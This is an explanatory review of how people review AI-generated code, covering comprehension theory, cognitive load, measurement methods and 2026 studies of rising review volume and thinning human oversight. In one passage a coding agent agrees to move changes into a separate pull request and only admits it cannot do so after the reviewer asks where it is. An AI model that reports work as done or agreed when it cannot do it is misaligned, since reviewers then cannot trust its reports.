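# Human Review of AI-Generated Code: Cognitive Load and the Effect of Readable, Predictable Structure

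## What does reviewing code demand of the reader?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program and decides whether to accept it. Most software teams do this in some form, and for decades people wrote nearly all the code under review. Now a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code and runs tests with little human direction, can prepare a whole change and submit it for review. In many teams, a person still has to check the change and take responsibility for it.

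A change meant to make code review easier can affect how fast the reviewer reads, how hard the reading feels, or how many faults the reviewer finds, and improving one may not improve the others. A tidy layout might let a reviewer finish sooner and feel surer while missing the same faults as before, so a study that only timed its readers is weak evidence about what they caught. Most research on how people review and understand code used code that people wrote. Applying it to generated code rests on the reasoning that the reader's memory and attention have the same limits regardless of how the code was produced.

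### From submission to merge

Programmers keep the accepted version of their software in a shared codebase and edit a separate copy, called a branch. When the edits are ready, the author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the shared codebase. According to *About pull requests*, a guide from the code-hosting site GitHub, the author describes the change, automated checks build the program and run its tests, reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author revises. Someone merges the branch once the required reviews and checks have passed. Until then, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the page lists whatever still blocks the merge, such as a missing approval.

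The reviewer mostly looks at the diff, a display of the lines added and removed, which leaves out most of the program. Git, the version-tracking software that GitHub is built on, shows three unchanged lines before and after each edit by default (*diff-context-options*, 2025). A reviewer who wants to know what else uses the edited function, or what a variable held forty lines earlier, has to look elsewhere in the code.

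Teams approve changes in different ways. In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) observed 34 reviews at a company that uses Gerrit, a tool in which reviewers vote from −2 to +2. At that company, a change needs a total of at least +2, and a single −2 effectively blocks it. At Google, nearly every change needs three kinds of approval: another engineer confirms that the code is comprehensible and does what its author claims, an owner of the affected part of the codebase accepts the change, and someone with a qualification in the programming language checks that the code follows house style. In practice, one person often gives all three.

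After a reviewer comments, the author usually uploads a new version, and the reviewer reads the code again with the earlier comment in mind. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that even a useful comment can lead to an incomplete fix, or to a good fix that a later edit undoes. The reviewer therefore has to check the fix as well as the original code.

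### What reviewers look for

Formal review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described code inspections, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Most teams now use a lighter process that runs through a software tool and needs no meeting. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft why they review code. The top reason was finding defects for 44% of them and improving the code, for instance by making it more readable or removing dead code, for 39%. Smaller groups gave priority to hearing alternative solutions, spreading knowledge, or keeping the team aware of changes.

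Bacchelli and Bird also sorted 570 comments from real reviews at the company, and the results did not match the stated motives for reviewing. Improvements accounted for 29% of the comments and defects for 14%. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic, mostly simple mistakes such as a missed corner case, and only six concerned high-level problems.

These counts cannot show how many faults the reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many the code contained, but they do hint at what makes review difficult. Programmers surveyed said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review, and much more than improving the code. Interviewees named understanding the change as their main challenge, and 91% of the programmers surveyed said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Reviewers can object to a clumsy name in a file they have never seen, but they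 have to know what a condition is for to see that it is wrong.

People draw opposite lessons from this record. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites it in arguing that coding agents supersede human inspection. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues expect teams to lose most of the knowledge transfer and shared ownership that come from reading one another's work if review is fully automated. Google's engineers care more about whether others will be able to understand a change over time than about whether it is correct today. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found practitioners in blogs and forum threads sharply split on whether human review is still necessary. Of the purposes of review, finding faults demands the most of the reader, and a small example shows why.

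### A function with one fault

Suppose a shop allows refunds up to and including 30 days after delivery, and a pull request contains this function, written in Python, to apply the rule:

```python
def is_refund_due(order, request_date):
    """Decide whether the customer is owed a refund."""
    if order.already_refunded:
        return False
    if request_date < order.delivery_date:
        return False
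    elapsed = request_date - order.delivery_date
    days_since_delivery = elapsed.days
    if days_since_delivery < 30:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

Each `return` ends the function and gives an answer. The function refuses a customer who has already had a refund, refuses a request made before delivery, and otherwise counts the days since the parcel arrived. Other code handles orders that never arrived. The fault is in the ninth line, which uses `<` ("less than"), so a customer who asks on day 30 is refused even though the policy allows the refund. The function gives the right answer for days 29 and 31, so tests that skip day 30 would still pass. Changing `<` to `<=` ("less than or equal to") fixes the fault.

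### How people work out what code does

In what researchers call bottom-up comprehension, a reader starts with individual statements and works out what they do together. In the refund function, the reader notices a subtraction of two dates, then a count of days, then a comparison with 30, and concludes that the last part checks whether the request is recent enough. In top-down comprehension, the reader starts with an expectation, drawn from documentation or knowledge of the field, and refines it until it matches particular lines. Someone who knows how shops work sees the name `is_refund_due`, expects a time limit, and looks for one. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022) note in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* that certain features of code, known as beacons, can confirm or prompt such an expectation. The number 30 beside a variable called `days_since_delivery` is a beacon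 for a time limit.

Readers switch between top-down and bottom-up reading as it suits them. Top-down reading relies a good deal on names, and Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, notes that experimenters remove the meaning from names when they want to force people to read bottom-up.

Recognising familiar code saves effort, but it is risky for a reviewer looking for faults. Feitelson reports that when experimenters changed where a standard counting loop started or stopped, readers made many more errors about what the loop did, apparently because they expected the usual version. Similarly, a reviewer who recognises "a 30-day limit" in the refund function may supply the correct rule from memory and never check the sign. This is an inference, since the loop result came from a comprehension task, not a code review.

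In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 reviews from their own queues. In 23 of these, the reviewer gathered context before inspecting the code, usually from the pull request's title and description. The researchers interpreted what reviewers did next using Stanley Letovsky's 1987 theory, in which a reader's mental model of a program has three layers: the specification (what the code should achieve), the implementation (what it does), and the annotation (which lines serve each goal).

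In the refund function, the specification is "up to and including 30 days", the implementation is "fewer than 30 days", and the annotation links them through the ninth line. A reader can find the fault only by having all three and comparing the two wordings. Yet the policy isn't in the function's twelve lines. It may be in the pull request description or a linked ticket, or perhaps only somebody in customer service knows it. Feitelson points out more generally that real code often relies on knowledge its authors never wrote down. A reviewer who doesn't know the policy can follow every statement and still have nothing to compare the code with.

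The reviewers whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed also pictured the solution they expected to find, and they worked faster when the code matched it. One said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see", before approving. The vaguer the expectation, the more easily faulty code can match it. For example, the faulty function would match an expectation of "some check against 30 days". Reviewers did not always aim for full understanding. Some read only the parts within their expertise, or relied on the tests when a change was very large, and one said that a whole change would not fit into their head.

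Gullstrand Heander and colleagues explain this economy by treating review as decision-making. Their ten participants first oriented themselves, then went through cycles of understanding the code and judging it, with understanding serving to reach a verdict. The process resembled how fire commanders decide under pressure, when they recognise a situation as typical and take the first action that seems likely to work. The refund function looks like many others, so reviewers can easily recognise it in the same quick way. Both studies are small and neither counted missed faults, so they describe how experienced reviewers work but do not show which habits catch the most errors.

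### What has to fit in the head at once

Working memory holds the very small amount of information that a person is using at the moment. Estimates of its capacity have fallen over the years. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* reports George Miller's 1956 estimate of about seven units and Nelson Cowan's later estimate of about four. *Theoretical basis for code presentation* (Speicher and Chandrasekar, 2025) applies this research to programming and gives a capacity of three to five "chunks".

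What counts as one chunk depends on the person. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, use the written word "characteristics" as an example. A fluent reader retrieves it whole from long-term memory, while someone just learning to read English has to hold a string of separate marks in working memory. The tight limits of working memory apply to new information and effectively disappear for material the person has already learned and organised.

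A reviewer checking the ninth line of the refund function step by step has to remember that the policy includes the thirtieth day. They also need to know that `days_since_delivery` is 0 on the day of delivery, so 30 is the last day the policy allows, and that `<` excludes equality. Then they have to think of trying 30, which nothing on the screen prompts them to do. With 30, the comparison is false, so the `else` branch runs and the function returns `False`. To see the conflict, the reviewer must compare that result with the policy, which they may have read several minutes and two files ago. They must also confirm that the two earlier checks let a customer on day 30 through. The fifth line uses `<` correctly, so being suspicious of every `<` doesn't help.

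That is five or six items, which is as much as or more than someone can hold when handling them one by one. The total is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this function. An experienced programmer has probably met many off-by-one errors, in which a count or limit is wrong by one. That programmer may remember the sign, the limit and the habit of trying the boundary value as a single chunk, leaving capacity for the policy.

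### Which part of the load can presentation remove?

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on limited working memory and attention. Cognitive load theory began in the 1980s as an account of how students learn, and it divides the load by source.

Intrinsic load depends on the material and what the person already knows. Sweller and colleagues hold that it changes only if the material changes or the person gains expertise. In the refund function, it comes from the inclusive limit, the counting of days and the comparison between them. Better names would not reduce this load, because the reader would still have to understand the thirtieth day as a special case.

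Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. If the author had written `d2` for `days_since_delivery` and nested the three conditions inside one another, the function would apply the same policy and give the same answers, but the reviewer would have to remember what `d2` stands for and which conditions are in force at each line. Clear names and simple structure remove this extra work. They change only the presentation, so in the theory's terms they can reduce only extraneous load. The line between material and presentation is not always clear, since an author who deletes a pointless condition has, in one sense, changed the material. But the reviewer's irreducible task is to decide whether the code obeys the rule, so a condition that the rule never required adds extraneous load.

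Germane load is the effort of learning. In 1998, Sweller and his co-authors treated it as a third type of load that replaced extraneous load whenever extraneous load fell. Total load should therefore never have dropped, but experiments showed that it did. The 2019 version of the theory instead defines germane load as the share of working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic part of the task, and no longer counts it toward the total. Some researchers would drop the concept. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* quotes Slava Kalyuga's view that germane load is essentially indistinguishable from intrinsic load and may be redundant.

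In cognitive load theory, intrinsic and extraneous load add together, so good presentation should help most where the logic is already hard and the reader has little capacity left. But the freed capacity helps reviewers find faults only if they use it for checking, and they could just as easily finish early. The theory therefore gives reason to expect clear code to be easier to read, but much weaker reason to expect reviewers to find more faults in it.

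The evidence for cognitive load theory also comes largely from teaching. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the early experiments did not try to measure load; if a teaching method derived from the theory improved results, researchers took that as support for the theory. Applying the theory to code requires a further inference. Speicher and Chandrasekar apply it to code for blind and low-vision programmers, who cannot glance back at a line to refresh their memory. They propose a view of code with less nesting and fewer variables to track at once, but they have not yet tested whether it reduces cognitive load.

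### How researchers measure load

Researchers usually measure cognitive load with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. The questionnaire costs almost nothing, but White, Rose and colleagues (2026) object in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* that it captures only what a developer remembers once the task is over. *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2025) instead used a questionnaire with separate scores for intrinsic, extraneous and germane load, because NASA-TLX may not separate the sources of effort well. An overall score could fall after names in the code were changed without showing that the new names were the reason.

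Eye trackers record where people look, for how long, and how far their pupils widen. They record this during the task, so the data don't depend on the reader's memory. The data are hard to interpret, though, because a long stare at the ninth line of the refund function could mean that the reader is confused or is about to find the fault.

Brain measures capture mental activity more directly, though each has limitations. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical signals through the scalp with precise timing, but blinks and muscle movements contaminate the signals, and their source in the brain is hard to locate. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, but the signal lags by several seconds and participants have to lie still in a scanner, unlike in an ordinary review with many files open. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS)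 measures similar changes by shining light through the skull. It can be worn at a desk, although it reaches only the outer layers of the brain. White and colleagues list expense, delicate calibration and noise as reasons why physiological tracking, including eye tracking, is rarely used outside the laboratory. Still, Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite an fMRI study to support the view that reviewing code requires more decision-making and analysis than comprehension alone does.

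White and colleagues used a cheaper method that driving researchers developed to study distraction. A small motor on the participant's arm or shoulder vibrates every three to five seconds, and the participant responds by pressing a button worn on a finger. The more attention the reading takes, the slower the press. The researchers discarded presses faster than a tenth of a second as accidents and counted anything slower than two and a half seconds as a miss. They also had to drop the periods when people were typing, because typing itself delays the press. Reaction time can reveal strain that people do not report, and in this experiment it rose while the NASA-TLX ratings did not change. However, it cannot show whether a difficult rule or a bad name caused a delay, and the vibration also takes some of the participant's attention.

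Readings from these instruments are also ambiguous because effort doesn't always rise with difficulty. *Learning to Program != "One-Size-Fits-All"* (2025) cites a warning that a difficult task does not necessarily produce greater mental effort. One plausible reason is that people give up. A reviewer who skims the refund function and approves it may well show a lower load than one who works through the day-30 case.

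### Reading, understanding and finding the fault

Researchers also measure the readability and understandability of code. Readability is how easy the text is to read, as judged by people or estimated by a formula. Understandability is how quickly and correctly people can work out what the code does, so measuring it requires a task, such as predicting the output or answering questions about the function. Wyrich and colleagues point to evidence that the two are not necessarily correlated. They reviewed 95 comprehension experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and concluded that researchers often leave comprehension undefined, so whatever they measure, such as correct answers or the time needed to find a bug, becomes the definition. Two experiments on "understandable" code may therefore have tested different abilities. People's own sense of how well they understood the code is not a reliable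 measure either. Feitelson describes a metric for deceptive code based on the difference between how well readers think they understood it and how well they actually did.

Fault detection needs its own test, in which experimenters put a known error, called a seeded fault, into the code and count how many readers report it. The day-30 error in the refund function could be the seeded fault. A reader might rate the function highly for readability because of its short lines and plain names, and correctly explain that it grants a refund when fewer than 30 days have passed since delivery. That explanation would earn full marks for understanding, but the reader could still approve the pull request without asking whether "fewer than 30" is what the shop promised. Another reviewer, given the same logic with names like `d2`, might complain about every line and take three times as long, but then try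 the value 30 out of habit and find the fault.

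## How much has AI-generated code added to reviewers' work?

A reviewer's workload depends on how many pull requests arrive, how many lines each one contains, and how much effort each line takes to check. Coding agents could increase any of these, and the remedies differ. Clear names and simple structure may make a line easier to check, but they don't reduce the number of pull requests agents submit.

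Several studies from 2026 looked at people reviewing AI-generated code in their ordinary work, so their findings don't need to be extrapolated from human-written code. They describe how long review takes, how much of it people still do and how it feels. Because none of them deliberately added faults to the code, they provide only indirect evidence of how many errors reviewers miss.

### More code, but no clear rise in finished software

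The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, covers more than 700 software companies. It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells tools for measuring the work of engineering teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the data included 300 million events, such as pull requests and commits (saved sets of edits), along with records from task-tracking software. The data covered more than 700,000 employees from 2021 to March 2026. The figures below come from press reports in October 2026.

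Chen and Stratton worked out when each company began using coding assistants, which complete code that a person is mostly writing, and when it began using coding agents. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at companies adopting a tool with the change over the same period at companies not adopting it at that point. This removes trends that affect every company alike, but not the effects of other changes a company made when it adopted agents, such as a new push for output.

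Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reported that after companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which teams completed whole features, as recorded in tools such as Jira, did not change by a statistically significant amount. The features also did not become larger or more complex, which might have explained the extra code. The lack of a significant change does not prove that output stayed the same, but a sample of this size would probably have shown an increase in features as large as the increase in code.

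Review seems to account for much of the gap. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Comments per pull request rose 35%, and the share of employees who review code rose 14%. Infobae reports that human reviewers sent back nearly twice the proportion of pull requests for changes.

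The 49% is calendar time, including waiting. If a reviewer opens a pull request on its tenth day and reads it for twenty minutes, the record shows ten days. The 35% rise in comments may overstate the extra work, since AI agents wrote 23% of the review comments in the data. If the rise includes their comments, people may have written only about 4% more per pull request than before (135 × 0.77 ≈ 104). The near-doubling in requests for changes is better evidence of extra work, because it concerns human reviewers and each request normally leads to another look at the code.

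In an earlier post about a preliminary version of the research, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, Jellyfish also reported no significant increase in features shipped. But it said that pull requests in its own data were moving through the process faster. The later analysis separates agents from assistants and runs to March 2026, so the slowdown may have come with agents, although Jellyfish's post lacks the detail to confirm this.

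Researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania found a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents that edit code alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers attributed the gap to human bottlenecks in the later stages of development, which include testing and release as well as review, so it doesn't measure review alone.

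### Illustration: a queue that grows by 23 a week

Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests a week, the most it can review. It adopts coding agents, and submissions rise by 23%, the average increase that Chen and Stratton found. The team now receives 123 a week and still reviews 100, so the backlog grows by 23 each week. After ten weeks, 230 pull requests are waiting. If the team reviews them in order, a new one waits about 2.3 weeks, even though no single review has become harder.

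If each review also takes 10% longer, the team gets through about 91 a week, and after ten weeks about 320 are waiting, or three and a half weeks of work. A small increase in effort per review therefore adds a lot to the backlog once a team is at its limit. Adding reviewers has a similarly large effect in the other direction. If reviews take as long as they used to and the team has 14% more capacity, it handles 114 a week, and only 90 are waiting after ten weeks.

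The team and its weekly capacity are invented, and real submissions vary from week to week. But the queue keeps growing as long as the team receives more changes than it can review. Eventually the team has to slow submissions, add reviewers, review less carefully or let some changes through without human review.

### What one company did with three times the pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit developers' use of AI tools, which made it a favourable setting for gains in output.

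The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. More developers were also contributing, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

The company absorbed the increase mostly by changing who reviewed the code and how. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share with silent approvals, in which a person accepts the change without writing anything, stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews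 a month and gave roughly twice as many silent approvals.

Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the company's records don't include how long they spent reading. Still, reviewers are unlikely to have read twice as many pull requests as closely as before. Pull requests that received a commented human review also took longer than before. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of them took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes bypassed commented human review.

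He and colleagues looked for signs that thinner review had let more faults through. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request, but they also opened more new features, so the increase was not specific to repairs. These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues acknowledge that such measures miss faults that take months to surface and code that works but is hard to maintain.

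Meta, a much larger company, has described the same pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the lines of code in the average change merged by a person rose by 105.9%. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and coding agents were responsible for more than 80% of that growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, although the paper does not give a figure, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

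Meta responded by letting software approve some changes without a human reviewer. Its system estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, excludes sensitive kinds of code, and has a language model check what remains. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, but the system selects changes that look safe, so the comparison mostly reflects that selection and doesn't show that software reviews code better than people do. Human reviewers are left with the harder changes, so they may have fewer reviews to do but find the average one more demanding.

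### What reviewers say has changed

Company records show how many pull requests people approve but not how tiring the work is. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers directly. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most chosen because they reviewed a lot, and then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented in the company's code repositories. The survey ran from 29 July to 21 August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. The median respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week.

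Only people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted authoring answered the questions about what had changed, and each saw only some of those questions. Each comparison below therefore rests on 242 to 322 answers. The overall response rate was 9%, and people with complaints about review may have been more willing to reply.

| Since AI-assisted authoring began | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree | Clear change? |
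|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% | Yes, more |
| I feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% | Yes, more |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% | Yes, more |
| The author cannot explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | Yes, more |
| I spend extra time on poorly explained changes | 42% | 25% | Yes, more |
| Code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% | Yes, more |
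| The description lacks needed context | 20% | 47% | Yes, less |
| Code breaks conventions of architecture or style | 33% | 34% | No |
| Review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% | Yes, agree |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% | Yes, agree |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% | Yes, agree |

Size has the widest margin of any complaint about the code itself. It is also a common complaint, since 47% of those asked said that at least half the pull requests they reviewed were too large. Keeping up with the volume and pace of review had become more difficult for 56%, while 22% said the opposite.

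Reviewers reported no clear change in how often code breaks conventions. Some interviewees complained about such breaches, and one described an obviously generated change that ignored how the product's code was normally written. But about as many survey respondents saw more breaches as saw fewer. The survey had around 300 answers, so it could have missed a small change. Breaches are not rare, since a third of respondents saw them at least half the time. Still, the lack of a clear change gives little support to the idea that unconventional code is the main thing AI has added to reviewers' work.

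Reviewers reported that descriptions lacking context have become less common, but that they spend more time on poorly explained changes and more often meet authors who cannot justify their changes. One possible explanation is that agents write fuller descriptions of what a change does, while the person submitting it knows less about why it was made. Interviewees described authors who passed review comments to an agent and returned its answer, which left the reviewer coaching the agent through the author.

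Most reviewers (71%) also said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because automated checks now catch small mistakes before reviewers start reading. Others had to make it because they could not read everything. One said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Interviewees worried about cognitive debt, in which people who have no time to read changes lose track of how their software works.

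Interviewees said the same mistakes kept returning and that code authors ignored their comments, while survey respondents said both problems had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads meet these problems more often. The survey is the better guide to the company as a whole, but the interviews describe the experience of the people who do most of its reviewing.

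### What reviewers found helpful

Newman and colleagues asked respondents which organisational and workflow changes had helped most, apart from using AI to review, and let each person choose two. The most common choice, at 27%, was expecting authors to review their own code before submitting it, followed by giving reviewers more context about the author's intent and decisions, at 26%. Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the codebase was chosen by 19%, while 16% chose management encouraging code review and 15% chose a rule that a pull request must be ready before anyone asks for review.

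Most of these measures move work from the reviewer to the author, who is better placed to do it. An author who checks a change once can save several reviewers from having to find the same problem. The choices also reflect which measures people had encountered. Only 18% had used or seen a block on pull requests above a certain size or complexity, and 11% put it in their top two, a fairly high share given how few had encountered it. The block also addresses the complaint with the widest margin in the survey.

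Reviewers most commonly managed their attention by reading selectively within a pull request, which 57% had done more than before. This helps them get through the queue, but the parts they skip go unchecked. Reviewers gave their opinions about what helped, but Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the strategies shortened reviews or caught more faults.

Of the respondents, 82% had also tried using AI to review code, and many more thought it improved the quality and speed of their reviews than thought the opposite. Yet those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, and if anything had slightly more. Perhaps people turn to AI review because they are already overwhelmed, but AI comments may also create work of their own. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

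### What human review remains

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written in popular GitHub repositories, defined as those with at least 100 stars. Of these pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review. Of those with a recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed 58.8%, people alone 10.1%, and both together 31.1%.

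Many repositories review few pull requests of any kind, so Duma and colleagues also looked separately at repositories that had received them from both agents and humans. In these, 71.1% of 9,616 agent pull requests had a recorded review, compared with 65.5% of 5,574 human ones. People took part in 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, which suggests that they don't ignore agents' code more than other people's code.

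Among reviewed pull requests, people alone had reviewed 25.2% of those written by humans but only 8.1% of those written by agents. On agent pull requests, 25.9% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Some of these instructions are useful, because a reviewer who has found a problem may simply tell the agent to fix it, but a count of human comments still overstates how much judging people do.

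Duma and colleagues may have undercounted reviews because they counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed. A maintainer may have read it and approved it silently, as often happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. Duma and colleagues also did not adjust for size or difficulty, so maintainers may have treated agent pull requests differently because the work in them was different.

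*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined discussions attached to particular blocks of changed code in 300 public projects. A person had opened the review in 116,874 discussions of human-written code and 6,519 discussions of agent-written code. Those about agent-written code were 11.8% longer. Discussions of human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about one extra comment for every five discussions.

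Part of that increase is the agent's own replies. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, and said it could not create one only after the reviewer asked where it was. Requests for clarification made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on human-written code. Reviewers also more often suggested a change to agents' code without giving a reason. This fits the pattern of steering that Duma and colleagues found. Asking why a line exists is less useful when a model wrote it and the person responsible may not know.

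### More code, or more effort per line?

The studies that measured output let us roughly separate changes in the number of pull requests from changes in their size. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the others.

| Setting | Pull requests | Lines per pull request | Total lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton's companies, after adopting agents (Infobae) | +23% | about +6% | +30% |
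| Meta, per developer, over one year (Adams and colleagues) | +51% | +106% | about +210% |
| The company told to double output, per developer, early 2025 to April 2026 (He and colleagues) | +105% | about +16% | about +138% |

The total for Meta is the least certain, because the size figure covers changes that people merged, while the count may include others. At the company told to double output, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, a larger shift than the average shows. Even so, the three settings clearly differ, with Meta's reviewers facing changes twice as long and reviewers at Chen and Stratton's companies mostly facing more changes. Splitting large changes would therefore help Meta's reviewers more.

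Nobody has measured effort per line directly. The closest estimate comes from He and colleagues, who compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the number of lines and files. After the mandate, the AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. The label was not assigned at random, so AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that line counts don't measure. Taken at face value, these increases are modest compared with the doubling in pull requests per reviewer.

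Chen and Stratton's results suggest a larger penalty. At their companies, pull requests rose by 23% and the share of employees reviewing by 14%, so if total staff numbers held steady, each reviewer had only about 8% more to handle. Pull requests were also barely longer. Yet people sent back nearly twice the proportion for changes, which is hard to explain by volume alone. Chen and Stratton compared companies before and after adoption, so their results would include any decline across all submissions, for example if authors had become less careful with everything they submitted, along with anything else that changed at the same time. He and colleagues would miss such a decline because they compared labelled with unlabelled changes in the same month.

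The evidence that AI-generated code has given reviewers more code to review is therefore strong. The evidence that each line takes more effort to review is weaker, and findings range from almost no added effort to a substantial amount. Some of the added effort may also have little to do with how the code reads. One reviewer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed used to read changes from trusted coworkers more lightly. Now that reviewer can't tell how much of a change the coworker has checked, and gives every pull request the scrutiny once kept for an intern's. Better names would not restore that trust, because the reviewer still wouldn't know what the author did before submitting.

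## Is generated code harder to understand than code people write?

Reviewers can struggle with generated code for two reasons. They did not write it, so they have no memory of why each line is there. The code may also be hard to read because it has tangled logic, vague names or pointless comments. Rewriting a function more clearly fixes only the second problem.

There is much stronger evidence that authorship matters than that generated code is harder to read. People find fewer faults in code they produced with a model than in code they wrote alone, and fewer still in code they have never seen. Researchers comparing human-written and generated functions find differences in style but no general loss of readability.

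### Finding faults in one's own code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people understand code they have just produced. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers with at least basic knowledge of Java. The three small problems in the experiment were removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. Each solution was a single Java method.

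The experiment had a crossover design, in which every participant went through every condition. They solved one problem alone and another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which problem went with which condition, so that an easy problem could not favour one condition. Participants did not know that a test of understanding would follow, because people who expect one may study the code unusually closely.

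Once a participant's two solutions had passed a set of tests, the experimenter added four faults to each. A prepared solution to the remaining problem contained five. Typical faults changed a number by one, reversed a condition or swapped a plus for a minus. The day-30 error in the refund function has the same effect as an off-by-one change. Participants then searched for the faults. They could see the problem description beside the code, but they could not run the code or look anything up.

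| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with the model | Had not seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Adjusted mean time per fault found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Correct lines wrongly marked as faults | 3 of 127 markings | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

The adjusted times come from a statistical model that accounts for the problem, task order, and each person's experience and skill. They are lower than the plain averages of 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds, partly because the calculation gives less weight to a few very slow searches.

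Participants clearly did worse on unseen code. The gap between self-written and model-assisted code is less certain. It was 12 faults out of 140, and the statistical model estimates a 22% saving in time per fault, with a plausible range of 1% to 38%.

Memory seems to explain much of that gap. For each marked fault, the researchers asked whether the participant had remembered the original line or worked out the problem. On average, participants attributed 59.3% of the faults they found in self-written code to memory, compared with 34.3% in model-assisted code. Applying those averages to the totals gives about 74 remembered faults and 50 worked-out ones in self-written code, compared with 38 and 74 in model-assisted code. Reasoning therefore made up for much, but not all, of what participants could not recall. Five participants also said that the mistakes they made while programming had taught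 them where to look.

Participants also took longer per fault when more of their final code came directly from the model, and when more of the wording in their prompts came directly from the problem description. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the finding is tentative and needs further study. It is consistent with the interviews, in which ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

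People were partly aware of the difference. Before they looked for faults, 12 of the 33 participants rated their understanding of the self-written solution higher, three rated the model-assisted one higher, and 18 rated them equally. Higher ratings were associated with finding faults faster.

### Ten minutes saved, half a minute added

Participants took 24 minutes and 41 seconds on average to solve a problem alone and 14 minutes and 31 seconds with the model. They saved about ten minutes of writing but later spent half a minute longer searching for faults. Counting only time, someone would have to return to the code about twenty times before the extra checking cancelled out the saving.

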